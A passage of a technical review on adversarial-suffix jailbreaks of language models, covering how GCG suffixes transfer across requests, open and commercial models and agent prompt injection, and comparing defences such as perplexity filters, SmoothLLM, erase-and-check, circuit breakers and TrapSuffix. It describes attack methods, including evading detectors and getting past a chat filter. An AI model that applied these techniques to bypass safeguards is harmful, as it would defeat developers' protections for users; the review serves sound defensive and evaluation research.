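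Wang and colleagues then added attention to the loss, so the search favoured suffixes that attracted more attention from the model. The average success rate across seven models rose from 64.3% to 70.6%. It rose from 48% to 58% on Llama-2-7B, but only from 94% to 95% on Mistral-7B, where there was little room to improve. Rewarding attention therefore helps the search, but the new suffixes contain different tokens and may differ in other ways. Blocking the model's attention to a successful suffix, without changing any tokens, would better test whether attention causes the suffix to work.

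Reducing the model's attention to the request does not always make an attack more successful. That attention averaged 0.0456 with ordinary GCG suffixes and 0.0417 with the new suffixes. AutoDAN, an attack that evolves readable prompts, reduced it to 0.0119 but succeeded on only 35% of requests to Llama-2-7B. According to the researchers, a model that pays too little attention to the request may agree to it and then write about something else.

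Attention, the refusal direction and the agreeable first word could all be parts of one process. If a suffix draws attention away from the harmful words, less information about them may reach the activations that produce a refusal, which would make an agreeable first word more likely. This is a conjecture, and testing it would require changing attention and measuring the effect on the refusal direction.

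### Transfer between requests

Some suffixes work on many requests even when GCG optimised them for only one. Ball and colleagues also found suffixes that failed on the request they were optimised for but worked on others. Certain requests succeeded with many different suffixes, while others succeeded with almost none.

On every model, similarity of meaning between requests accounted for less than 5% of the variation in how successfully a suffix transferred from one to another. A suffix found with a request about fraud may therefore work nearly as well on one about a different crime. This fits the idea that suffixes mainly affect a model's general tendency to refuse, rather than its understanding of a particular request.

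How often suffixes transfer in this way depends heavily on the model. In Ball and colleagues' experiment with 20 requests on Llama-3.2-1B, the ordinary GCG suffixes succeeded in 1.38% of all combinations. Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) report in *AnchorRep* that suffixes they optimised on one request to Mistral-7B succeeded 51.3% of the time on unrelated requests.

Universal suffixes transfer between requests more reliably. Wang and colleagues repeated the test by Zou and colleagues on seven models, again optimising each suffix on 25 requests and trying it on 100 new ones. Ordinary GCG suffixes succeeded on 80.3% of the new requests on average, from 55% with Llama-3-8B to 96% with Mistral-7B. Suffixes also optimised to attract the model's attention succeeded on 91.7%. The researchers suggest that attention to the suffix depends little on the request before it.

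All of these suffixes were tested on the same model GCG used to find them, so high success rates like these are very little help to an attacker in predicting how well the suffixes would work on a closed model.

### Whether one open model is enough

Wertheizer and colleagues begin their paper with a warning that access to one open model may let an attacker compromise systems built on quite different ones. In its strongest form, the argument would make every closed model vulnerable:

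1. Anyone can download an open-weight model and search for suffixes on it.
2. The search will find a suffix that works on that model.
3. The same suffix will work on closed models.
4. No filter or other defence around a closed model will stop it.
5. An attacker with one open model can therefore attack any closed one.

The first premise is plainly true. The second is well supported for the small open models that researchers usually test, although GCG works less well on some of them. Whether the fourth holds depends on the service, since an operator can filter strange text or check the reply. Most of the disagreement is about the third.

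An attacker could collect suffixes from several open models and try each one, and a single success might be enough. Every new open model gives them another place to search. A weaker version of the argument could therefore hold even if transfer rates are low, provided the service allows many attempts and the failures on one request don't all have the same cause.

### Transfer to commercial models in 2023

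The strong version looked plausible in 2023. Zou and colleagues used 25 requests to optimise two suffixes on Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B, and a third on those models plus two versions of Guanaco, another open model. They then tested the suffixes on commercial models with 388 new requests, so a suffix had to transfer to both a new request and a new model to succeed. They also joined the three suffixes into a fourth. The last row counts a request as a success if any of the four suffixes worked.

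| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Request to begin with "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
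| Any of the four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

In the last row, which people often cite, the attacker gets several attempts at each request. The best single suffix worked on 34.5% of requests to GPT-4, still far above the 8.0% for plain requests. PaLM-2, a Google model, had a further disadvantage because the researchers checked eight replies each time and counted a success if any was harmful. The joined suffix did much better on GPT-3.5 but worse on GPT-4, which more often responded to such a long string with a request for clarification.

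One of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds on each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, rewording the readable part, and got nearly all of them to work. This is better evidence of what a person and a suffix can do together than of how well suffixes transfer on their own.

Zou and colleagues suspected that some of the suffixes' success on GPT-3.5 came from Vicuna's training on conversations with ChatGPT, which made it partly an imitation of the model under attack. Earlier research on image classifiers had shown that attacks transfer well between a model and its imitations. If they were right, the GPT-3.5 result is a poor guide to how well suffixes transfer between unrelated models.

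They wrote that the ideal test would be to build similar imitations of Claude and other models and attack those. They started by optimising suffixes on LLaMA models trained on Claude's replies. These suffixes had a higher average success rate across a group of commercial models than suffixes from their other source models. But that average can't show whether imitating Claude made the attack more effective against Claude itself.

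The ChatGPT connection cannot explain every result in the table, because a Vicuna suffix also worked on 31.7% of requests to PaLM-2. Some suffixes contain phrases that any capable model could understand. One that Zou and colleagues describe included an instruction to repeat the first sentence and put "Sure" next to it, which is close to the opening that GCG optimises for. Searches that used several models and requests seemed more likely to find such phrases. A suffix like this might transfer partly because other models can follow the instruction, whereas one that depends on peculiarities of Vicuna's activations would be less likely to transfer.

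Claude's low rates may also be due to more than its refusal training. Its chat interface seemed to have a filter that blocked some requests before the model answered them. In at least one case, the researchers got around the filter by first playing a word game with the model, but the attack was then no longer fully automatic.

### Later tests on other models

By 2024, it was clear that the 2023 results did not hold for every model. Liu and colleagues describe direct transfer as limited, and they cite work by Meade and co-authors in which models trained on preferences between replies resisted transferred suffixes. Liu and colleagues' own method uses a suffix from one model as the starting point for a further search on another. This can work well, but the attacker still needs white-box access to the target, so it doesn't show that suffixes transfer to closed models.

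Wang and colleagues optimised GCG suffixes on two open models and tried them on several commercial ones. The table shows the success rates according to GPT-4.

| Target model | Suffixes from Llama-2-7B | Suffixes from Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 version | 40% | 11% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 version | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, January 2024 version | 82% | 43% |
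| GPT-4, November 2023 preview | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini Pro | 15% | 5% |

The GPT-4 rate is far below the 46.9% that Zou and colleagues reported. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different versions of GPT-4, different source models and different numbers of attempts. OpenAI had received Zou and colleagues' results before publication and may have trained later versions to resist such suffixes. If so, GPT-3.5 did not benefit in the same way, since its later versions were more vulnerable than the June 2023 version.

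Newer models resisted more consistently. Wang and colleagues found very little transfer to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The average success rate on Gemini 1.5 Flash was 0.5% for GCG and 1% for GCG with the added attention term.

The choice of source model also matters. Llama-2-7B is harder to attack than Mixtral, but suffixes optimised on it did better on every target in the table. Ball and colleagues saw the same pattern in a different pair, where suffixes from Llama-3.2-1B worked more often on the less resistant Qwen2.5-3B than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama. A suffix that can overcome strong refusal training may be more than strong enough for a weaker model. If this holds generally, attackers will have more difficulty when their target is a closed model with better safety training than any open one.

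For transfer from Llama to Qwen, a stronger push away from refusal was associated with success, as it was for transfer between requests. From Qwen to Llama, Ball and colleagues found no reliable predictors, probably because too few suffixes worked. Their study is therefore least informative about the harder cases, which most resemble attacks on well-defended closed models.

Wertheizer and colleagues found that suffixes transfer much more between models that represent harmful requests similarly, but only within families of related models. They compared 20 models using a measure that is close to 1 if two models treat the same requests as similar to one another, and close to 0 if the patterns are unrelated. Within families, the rank correlation between similarity and transfer was 0.91. Between families it was −0.34, so more similar pairs had somewhat less transfer. An attacker who wants to break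 a closed model usually has to cross between families, where high similarity doesn't indicate that a suffix will transfer.

The researchers also trained models to represent harmful requests differently from another model. On Mistral-7B, this reduced the success of transferred suffixes from 36% to about 1%. The experiment does not show that reduced similarity caused the drop, because transfer also disappeared when they left out the part of the training that made the representations differ. The remaining parts included training towards the refusal direction.

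A suffix can fail even on a close variant of the model it was found on, if the developer has trained that variant to resist such attacks. *Snare* (2026) reports that suffixes found on a base model had a success rate of zero on versions of that model given a small amount of defensive training. This doesn't mean that ordinary updates would have the same effect.

### Suffixes in attacks on agents

The most recent test of transfer to closed models concerns prompt injection, not jailbreaks. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) attacked agents in AgentDojo, a simulated environment with email, banking, travel and workplace messaging. They hid instructions, such as one to send an email, in places like calendar entries, and software checked whether the agent carried them out.

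The researchers used GCG to find 15 tokens to put before the instruction and 15 to put after it, so these are not purely suffixes. They optimised some sets of tokens for a single task and others for several tasks at once. They ran every search on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, then tested the tokens on seven other models, using only cases in which the injection had worked at least once on Qwen3-4B.

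| Target model | Tokens optimised for one task | Tokens optimised for several tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the source | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, with extended reasoning | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Under 2% | Under 2% |

The injections kept much of their effect on other Qwen models, even those more than 50 times as large. They almost always failed on models from other families, although Gemini was a partial exception. These transfer rates exclude the many injections that never worked on Qwen3-4B, and would have been lower with them included.

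The results are strong evidence against easy transfer, but they do not show how well suffixes transfer in jailbreaks. To send an email for the attacker, an agent has to abandon or extend its user's task and call the right tool with the right details. The instruction can be harmless, so refusal training may have little effect on whether the agent follows it. A model could resist injections because its developer trained it to ignore commands in documents, and still be vulnerable when its user adds a suffix to a harmful request.

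GPT-5 also resisted injections that TAP developed specifically for it. In this attack, one model writes an injection, observes how the target responds and tries improved versions. TAP succeeded in up to 4.7% of attempts on GPT-5, compared with about 45% on Qwen3-4B. Some of the drop in transfer therefore comes from GPT-5's general resistance to injection, not only from differences in how the two models process GCG's tokens.

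A closed model can still be vulnerable when suffixes fail to transfer to it, because TAP needs only the target's replies and attempted actions. When TAP was run four times on GPT-5 to find injections that would work across tasks, at least one attempt succeeded for 30% of the combinations of user task and attacker's goal.

Gradients may also give an attacker less of an advantage than the argument about open models implies. In two of AgentDojo's settings, a version of GCG that used random tokens instead of gradient-based shortlists succeeded about 33% of the time on Qwen3-4B, compared with about 25% for ordinary GCG. The random version still calculates the loss for each candidate, so it needs the probabilities of the target tokens, which many commercial services do not provide.

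### Overfitting to the source model

Running GCG for longer usually makes a suffix work better against the source model, the one GCG is running on, but can make the suffix work worse against other models. This is called overfitting. The early steps may find tokens that affect many models, while later ones exploit details that only the source model has.

In an invented example, suppose a suffix being optimised on an open model has a loss of 2.0 after 100 steps, 0.9 after 250 and 0.7 after 500. On a closed model, the same three versions might have losses of 3.0, 2.1 and 2.6. An attacker who kept the version with the lowest loss on the open model would choose the third, although the second would have a better chance of working on the closed model.

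Zou and colleagues observed this pattern when they optimised a suffix on four Vicuna and Guanaco models. Over the first half of the search, the loss fell sharply and the success rate on commercial models rose. In the second half, the loss levelled off and the success rate began to fall. Their main results still used the suffix with the lowest loss after 500 steps, so they may have understated how well GCG could transfer at the time.

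That single search is weak support for a general rule that longer optimisation reduces transfer. Hofer and colleagues' results are consistent with a related kind of overfitting. Tokens they optimised for several tasks did worse on Qwen3-4B than tokens optimised for a single task, but better on each of the larger Qwen models. Optimising for several tasks may have kept the search from relying on details of one task and one model. But Hofer and colleagues did not vary the search length, so other differences between the two sets of tokens could explain this.

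Overfitting to a model also differs from overfitting to a request. When Wertheizer and colleagues tried Mistral-7B suffixes on new requests to the same model, low-loss suffixes transferred about as well as high-loss ones. Further optimisation therefore did not make the suffixes more specific to their original requests, but it could still have made them more specific to Mistral, which a test on Mistral alone would not detect.

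## Defences against adversarial suffixes

A GCG suffix doesn't look like anything a person would type, it usually stops working when a few of its characters change, and finding it takes a lot of computation. Defenders have tried to exploit all three weaknesses. Several newer defences instead retrain the model so that suffixes affect it less or the search for them fails.

Soon after GCG appeared, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested the simplest defences on small open models in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023). Attackers have since developed faster searches and readable attacks, so the paper's success rates are mainly of historical interest, but its experiments show clearly how each defence works.

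### Filtering improbable text

A perplexity filter blocks text that a language model rates as very improbable. For a text of n tokens, the logarithm of its perplexity is

log PPL = −(1/n) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

and the filter blocks the text if this exceeds a threshold T. Dividing by n keeps long texts from scoring higher just because they are long. The table gives an example with invented probabilities, treating each word as one token.

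| Text | Probability of each token | Product | log PPL | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "how to bake bread" | 0.2, 0.5, 0.4, 0.25 | 0.01 | 1.15 | 3.2 |
| "lamp kite plum seven" | 0.001, 0.0001, 0.001, 0.0001 | 10⁻¹⁴ | 8.06 | 3,162 |

A threshold of 3 would separate the two texts. But if an attacker put the second after 36 tokens as ordinary as the first, the whole prompt would average only 1.84 and would pass. A windowed filter avoids this by scoring short stretches of the prompt separately.

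Jain and colleagues used windows of ten tokens. They set each threshold just high enough to let through every plain request in AdvBench, so the filters responded only to the suffixes. On five open models, the ordinary filter missed at most 1% of GCG's prompts and the windowed filter missed none.

The filters also blocked many harmless prompts, since spelling and grammar mistakes raise perplexity too. On average, the ordinary filter flagged 6.3% of a set of everyday instructions and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%, or 16% when Guanaco supplied the probabilities. Jain and colleagues considered this far too many prompts to refuse. They suggested passing flagged prompts to another defence, or using the flags to help find malicious users.

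An attacker who knows about the filter can add a term to GCG's loss function that penalises improbable text. In the researchers' tests, GCG had difficulty optimising for both objectives, and with a large penalty the attacks succeeded less often than plain requests. The best version succeeded 52% of the time, but the windowed filter still caught 68% of its prompts.

### Rewriting and random changes

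Another option is to break the suffix before the model processes it. Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt, reasoning that a paraphrase would preserve the request but not the suffix's exact tokens. The table gives attack success rates.

| Model | Request with suffix | The same, paraphrased | Plain request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
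| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing removed almost all of the suffix's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. It made little difference on Alpaca, which complied with nearly every harmful request even without the suffix. Alpaca's compliance rate fell slightly because ChatGPT, which did the paraphrasing, sometimes refused to paraphrase the request.

Paraphrasing also worsened the models' replies to ordinary instructions, by about 10% in general and 15% for Guanaco. ChatGPT occasionally answered a prompt instead of rewriting it, which probably contributed to the decline. An attacker with full access to the paraphrasing model could also defeat this defence.

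A milder method keeps the text but changes how the tokenizer divides it, for example by splitting "studying" into "study" and "ing". This reduced GCG's success rate from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco. However, Vicuna's compliance with plain harmful requests rose from 6% to 11%. Its refusal training had apparently covered only text divided in the usual way, which is another example of mismatched generalisation.

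SmoothLLM makes random changes to the characters instead. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, found that changing 10% of a suffix's characters could reduce its success rate to below 1%. Their defence works as follows:

1. Make N copies of the prompt and randomly change a fixed share of the characters in each. The changes can fall anywhere, because the defence does not know where a suffix begins.
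2. Run the model on every copy and have a judge decide whether each reply is a jailbreak.
3. Take a majority vote and return one of the replies on the winning side.

If α is the chance that the attack fails on any one copy, the chance that the defence works is

P = Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. If α is 0.8, the defence works 80% of the time with one copy, 94% with five and 99% with eleven. But if the attack survives most changes, so that α is only 0.4, five copies do worse than one, at 32%. Voting makes the more likely result even more likely, whichever it is.

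To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assume that a suffix always fails if at least k of its characters change and always works if fewer do, which they acknowledge is a simplification. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), which develops a probabilistic certificate for SmoothLLM, uses a weaker definition that does not require the attack to keep working after fewer than k changes. Both calculations depend on how fragile the suffix is, which a defender cannot know for a suffix nobody has found yet.

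SmoothLLM, which changes characters in the prompt, multiplies the computation needed for every reply. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) reports that such changes can also make a harmless question unintelligible to the model, and proposes changes that preserve the prompt's meaning instead.

### A guarantee for short suffixes

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents erase-and-check, a defence with a guarantee that does not depend on the suffix being fragile. The method deletes up to d tokens from the end of the prompt, one at a time, and runs a safety filter on the original and every shortened version. If the filter flags any of them, the system treats the prompt as harmful.

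Suppose the child in the marzipan example sends "How do I make marzipan? lamp kite plum". After three deletions, only the question remains, which the filter is already known to flag. In general, if the filter flags a request P, erase-and-check will flag P followed by any suffix of up to d tokens, regardless of how the attacker found the suffix or how much computation they used.

The guarantee does not cover harmful requests that the filter would miss without a suffix. It is therefore only as strong as the filter's accuracy on plain harmful requests, which was 92% when Kumar and colleagues used Llama 2 as the filter and 100% when they trained a small classifier, DistilBERT. Both figures are for requests from AdvBench, which also supplied DistilBERT's training data, so DistilBERT's accuracy on other requests could be lower.

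More checks also mean more chances of a false alarm. "How do I make marzipan stains disappear?" is harmless, but deleting the last words leaves a forbidden question. To reduce these errors, the researchers included shortened safe prompts in DistilBERT's training. With d set to 20, the system correctly classified 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT.

Protecting against a suffix of up to 20 tokens takes 21 checks per prompt. If the attacker can insert the tokens as one block anywhere in the prompt, a prompt of 100 tokens needs about 2,000 checks. If the attacker can scatter them, the system has to try every combination of deletions. For the same prompt, that takes about 167,000 checks for three scattered tokens and more than 10²⁰ for twenty, which is impossible in practice.

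A faster version checks only a random sample of the shortened prompts. When it checked 30% of them, it caught more than 90% of the adversarial prompts generated by GCG, but it doesn't guarantee detection.

### Training against attacks

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks during training so that it learns to resist them. In its standard form, the developer looks for model weights θ that solve

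min over θ of the average of [max over x′ near x of ℓ(f(x′), y)]

Here x is a training example, y is the correct response, f is the model and ℓ is the loss for a wrong response. The inner part finds x′, the most damaging altered version of each example, and the outer part adjusts the weights so that the model responds correctly to x′.

Adversarial training with GCG as the inner search is extremely slow, since a single suffix can take hours to find. Jain and colleagues therefore trained models on harmful prompts written by people instead. The resulting models still complied with 95–96% of requests that had a GCG suffix, almost exactly the same rate as before the training. A stronger version, which also penalised harmful answers, made the model repeat the same word in reply to almost everything.

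Latent adversarial training avoids the search for tokens by altering the model's internal activations. Activations can change gradually, so ordinary gradient methods work on them. If H is the model's activations for example x, the developer minimises the average of

ℓ(f(x), y) + λ × [max over H′ near H of ℓ(f(x; H′), y)]

The first term keeps the model accurate on normal inputs, the second makes it robust to altered activations H′, and λ sets the balance between them.

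This takes less computation, but still a lot. He, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* that generating the attacks can take about two-thirds of the computation. They reduced the total computation per training step by 29.6% on average, partly by generating the attacks on a smaller version of the model with its less important neurons removed. They also found that protecting only the last token fails, because the model's attention carries information from earlier suffix tokens past the defence.

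These savings came with a moderate loss of robustness. The experiments covered only text classifiers, so they don't show how the method would affect a chat assistant's answers to ordinary questions.

### Changing or reading activations

Circuit breakers, described in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), target harmful text regardless of which attack produces it. The training pushes the model's activations for harmful text away from their original values, so that a harmful reply breaks down as the model writes it. The training is also designed to keep the activations for ordinary text and refusals unchanged. Leaving refusals out of this second objective made the model more robust but less capable.

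Circuit breakers work very well against transferred GCG suffixes, but they can have severe side effects. Wertheizer and colleagues compared circuit breakers with their own method, AnchorRep, which trains a model to represent harmful requests differently from the way another model does. They tested both methods on harmless requests from a benchmark for excessive refusals and counted the garbled replies.

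| Model and defence | Success of transferred suffixes | Garbled replies to harmless requests | Change in refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers | 0% | 77.1% | −48.6 points |
| Llama-3-8B, AnchorRep | 1.1% | 0% | −7.7 points |
| Mistral-7B, circuit breakers | 1.0% | 22.1% | −2.4 points |
| Mistral-7B, AnchorRep | 1.0% | 0% | +4.1 points |

Refusals of harmless requests fell by 48.6 points on Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers, but most of the replies were gibberish. A test that measures only refusals would show this as an improvement. Garbling is probably less common in everyday use, because the benchmark's requests resemble harmful ones. The model's score on a general conversation test fell by only 0.18.

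Circuit breakers failed against long conversations, and they also failed every time against the embedding attacks in Schwinn and Geisler (2024), *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*. Embedding attacks require access to the model's internals, so a user cannot carry one out by typing.

AnchorRep's training loss balances five aims:

L = γS − αR + βD + εK + δQ

S is the similarity between the two models' representations of harmful requests, and R is how closely the trained model's activations for those requests align with its refusal direction. D measures how far the trained model's activations have moved from their original values, with harmless requests counting five times as much as harmful ones. K measures changes in its replies to harmless requests. Q, which is optional, trains the model on examples of refusals. The other letters are weights that the developer chooses.

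The weight on S needs careful tuning. On Mistral-7B, refusals of harmless requests rose by 4.1 points at the chosen weight, but by 76.4 points when the weight was too low, 49 points when it was too high and 32.4 points without S. Transfer disappears even without S, so making the representations differ seems to matter mainly for limiting the damage from the rest of the training.

AnchorRep also reduced the success of attacks aimed directly at the defended model in 21 of 25 combinations of attack and model, and never increased it. Some of this apparent success depends on what counts as a jailbreak. The defended models often gave fluent but useless replies, such as instructions involving an imaginary device, and the researchers did not count these as jailbreaks.

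A defender can also look for suspicious activations without retraining the model. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, first showed that an earlier detector of this kind, which had reported a success rate of zero for GCG in some settings, failed up to 53.4% of the time when the search took the detector into account. They then built a replacement that measures the strength of the refusal direction at several layers and token positions, giving 15 readings per prompt. If f is the list of readings, μ is the average list for known prompts and Σ describes how the readings normally vary together, the detector calculates

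d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

A large d means the combination of readings is unusual, even if each reading alone is normal. To get past this detector, an attacker must weaken the refusal direction enough to obtain a harmful answer while keeping the pattern across layers normal, and these aims conflict. The detector had an AUROC of 0.99 against the attack that beat the earlier detector. When the researchers attacked their own detector with full knowledge of it, their best attempt succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation.

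The base-rate problem still applies to this detector. Only its designers have tested it against adaptive attacks, which was also true of the earlier detector until Derya and Sunar tested it.

### Making the search fail

Most defences respond to a suffix after the attacker has found it. In *TrapSuffix*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) retrain the model to mislead the search itself. They choose 100 rare pieces of text as traps and train the model so that a suffix containing one scores well in GCG's search but doesn't produce a harmful answer.

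The training makes GCG's loss lower for suffixes with a trap than for random ones, but keeps both losses too high for the attack to work. Suppose a suffix needs a loss below 1 to succeed. If random suffixes have a loss of 2.6 and suffixes with a trap have a loss of 2.1, the search will move towards the traps and stay there. The training also shapes the gradients to favour the traps, so they are more likely to appear on GCG's shortlists. It also teaches the model to answer a trapped request with something harmless that is not a refusal, because some attacks stop searching as soon as they no longer detect a refusal.

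If an attack succeeds, its suffix will often contain a trap, which the operator can detect. Du and colleagues call this tracing, and they count a traced jailbreak as a successful defence. The model gave harmful answers in 124 of 1,500 attempts, or about 8%, compared with an average of 53% without any defence. Of those 124 attacks, 109 contained a trap, and excluding them lowers the success rate to about 1%. The table of results gives this rate as the fraction 0.01, but the abstract reports it as below 0.01%.

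One attack, designed to transfer between models, accounts for 91 of the 124 jailbreaks. It succeeded in about 30% of attempts, but its reported success rate is zero because every successful suffix contained a trap. An operator could prevent these jailbreaks by blocking prompts that contain traps before the model answers. If the operator only records those prompts, they would learn about the attack after the attacker had the answer.

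There is little evidence that the defence works against attackers who know about the traps. When GCG avoided all the known traps, it failed on all 25 requests to Qwen2.5-7B, even with searches of up to 4,000 steps. But in a test of the same size without the defence, GCG had succeeded on only four of 25 requests (16%). The drop from four successes to none is encouraging but could be partly due to chance.

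TrapSuffix adds almost no overhead when the model runs. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.7 points on Llama-3-8B, 1.5 on Qwen2.5-7B and 4.2 on Vicuna-13B. These scores don't measure whether the model refuses harmless requests more often.

### Whether the cost of search favours defenders

Jain and colleagues thought defenders of language models might have an advantage that defenders of image classifiers lack. An attack on an image can succeed after a single gradient calculation, but the GCG attack they tested used 513,000 model evaluations. A defence that made the search several times harder could therefore be useful even if a determined attacker could eventually get past it. They also argued that searches over text work poorly when they have two objectives, as their experiment with the perplexity penalty had shown. They warned that better search methods could remove this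 advantage.

Search now takes much less computation than it did then. Wang and Qi's version of GCG, for example, needed less than a tenth as many steps on Llama-2-7B-Chat. In 2026, automated research agents found search algorithms stronger than any of the published ones they started from, and *Claudini* concludes that any new defence should at least withstand attacks developed this way.

Searches have also become better at pursuing two aims at once. Turbal and colleagues' search produces readable prompts that still work as jailbreaks, and Derya and Sunar beat the earlier detector by including it in GCG's loss. GCG's inability in 2023 to combine a jailbreak with low perplexity was therefore a temporary limit of the search methods.

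A universal suffix can be reused across requests, so the total number of evaluations also overstates the computation needed for each one. A search with 513,000 evaluations that produces a suffix for 1,000 requests uses only 513 evaluations per request. SmoothLLM, by contrast, has to run the model several times on every prompt, including harmless ones.

The 13-fold increase that Derya and Sunar measured shows that a defence can still force an attacker to use more resources, and even then their best attack rarely worked. Defences help most when the developer keeps the weights secret, because the attacker must then rely on suffixes that transfer from other models or on searches that use only the model's replies. Jain and colleagues point out that someone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing, and then does not need a suffix.

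### Defences that also work on readable attacks

Several of these defences have little or no effect on an attack written in ordinary language. A perplexity filter allows fluent text by design. Erase-and-check can remove words from the end of a prompt, but it can't recover a direct question that has been rewritten as a story. Its guarantee covers only text added to a request that its safety filter already detects as harmful. Paraphrasing usually leaves the story intact.

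Du and colleagues' comparison tests show the difference. The table gives average success rates for GCG and AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts, across Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-13B. Llama Guard and WildGuard are safety classifiers, used here to check the model's replies.

| Defence | GCG | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 46% |
| Perplexity filter | 5% | 46% |
| SmoothLLM | 4% | 38% |
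| Llama Guard | 15% | 27% |
| WildGuard | 1% | 2% |
| TrapSuffix, not counting traced attacks | 2% | Under 1% |

The perplexity filter stopped no additional AutoDAN attacks on any of the three models. SmoothLLM cut AutoDAN's success rate on Llama-3-8B from 29% to 7% but barely helped on the other two. It added an average delay of 39 seconds, compared with about two seconds for WildGuard.

TrapSuffix did well against AutoDAN because AutoDAN also searches step by step and can fall into the traps. Du and colleagues acknowledge that TrapSuffix was not designed for attacks that rely only on a prompt's meaning, such as a story written by a person. AnchorRep reduced AutoDAN's success rate by 74 points on Mistral-7B but by only 4 on Llama-3-8B. TAP succeeded 42% of the time on the defended Llama-3-8B, down from 50% without the defence.

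An output classifier can work on both kinds of attack, but the difference between Llama Guard and WildGuard shows that its quality matters a great deal. This comparison did not include attacks adapted to the classifiers, and adaptive attacks beat most of the twelve defences in the 2025 study.

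## How the three methods compare across models and defences

Researchers have published success rates for payload splitting, nested scenarios and adversarial suffixes on dozens of models, but these figures seldom show which attack works best. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that differences in attack success rate often don't support conclusions about which system is safer or which attack is stronger, because some studies compare unlike experiments and others use a measure that doesn't capture what the researchers meant to measure.

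### What a fair comparison needs

Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, list six things a safety test should specify: what counts as harmful, what access the attacker has, how many attempts the attacker gets and when they stop, how the judge treats partial answers, what burden the defence places on ordinary users, and the model's exact version and settings.

Luo and Han found that some requests in JBB-Behaviors, a widely used test set, succeed on newer models without any attack, possibly because the requests no longer break the developers' rules. Unless researchers also test the requests without the attack, they will credit the attack with these successes.

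The three families also differ in where the attacker does the work. A search for a suffix can take hundreds of thousands of evaluations, but the attacker runs them on their own computer and sends the target only the result. A multi-turn attack might need only ten messages, but they all go to the target, where the operator can log them. A message limit could stop the multi-turn attack but would hardly affect the suffix attack, so no single query count compares the two fairly.

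A success can also be worth more on one model than on another. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) measures the share of a model's accuracy that a jailbreak destroys:

loss = (accuracy without the jailbreak − accuracy with it) ÷ accuracy without the jailbreak

On all five of the paper's benchmarks, jailbreaking reduced the performance of more capable models by a smaller share. So if an attack succeeds equally often on a weak model and a strong one, the strong model's answers are likely to be more useful to the attacker, because the model has more knowledge and jailbreaking degrades its answers less.

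### How the judge changes the result

Early work on suffixes often counted any reply as a success if it contained no phrase from a list of refusals. Hong and colleagues included a version of this rule in their review of prompt security and found errors in both directions. In one case, a model misread a word hidden in a picture made of characters and gave harmless advice about supporting children. The rule counted this as a successful attack because the model hadn't refused. In another case, the rule counted a harmful reply as a failure because the reply contained a phrase on the list, which includes wording as ordinary as "is not".

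The choice of judge can determine whether a defence appears to help. Hong and colleagues tested RPO, which adds an optimised safety instruction to the prompt. With RPO, the average attack success rate rose by 3.2 percentage points when scored by their main judge, a GPT-4.1 mini classifier, but fell by 2.0 points when scored by the refusal-phrase rule. Scores from the HarmBench judge, a model trained to recognise harmful replies, showed no clear effect.

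Giving the same judge different information can change the measured success rate more than switching judges. The HarmBench judge reads a reply together with a description of the behaviour to look for. Hong and colleagues tested it on 100 saved replies to ABJAttack, which disguises a request as a description of a person to analyse. When they used the attacker's disguised prompt as the behaviour description, the judge counted 94% of the replies as successes. When they used the original request, it counted 10%. Their main judge, which reads only the reply, counted 44%. They haven't yet compared these labels with human ones, so nobody knows which figure is most accurate.

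Researchers who have made that comparison report varying results. In Luo and Han's two sets of results, the HarmBench judge agreed with human labels 82% and 90% of the time, while ShieldLM, another judge model, agreed 69% and 79% of the time. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) reports that judging methods based on GPT-4 overestimate attack success by 27% on average. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six widely used judges on the same human-labelled replies, and describes this as probably the first such comparison.

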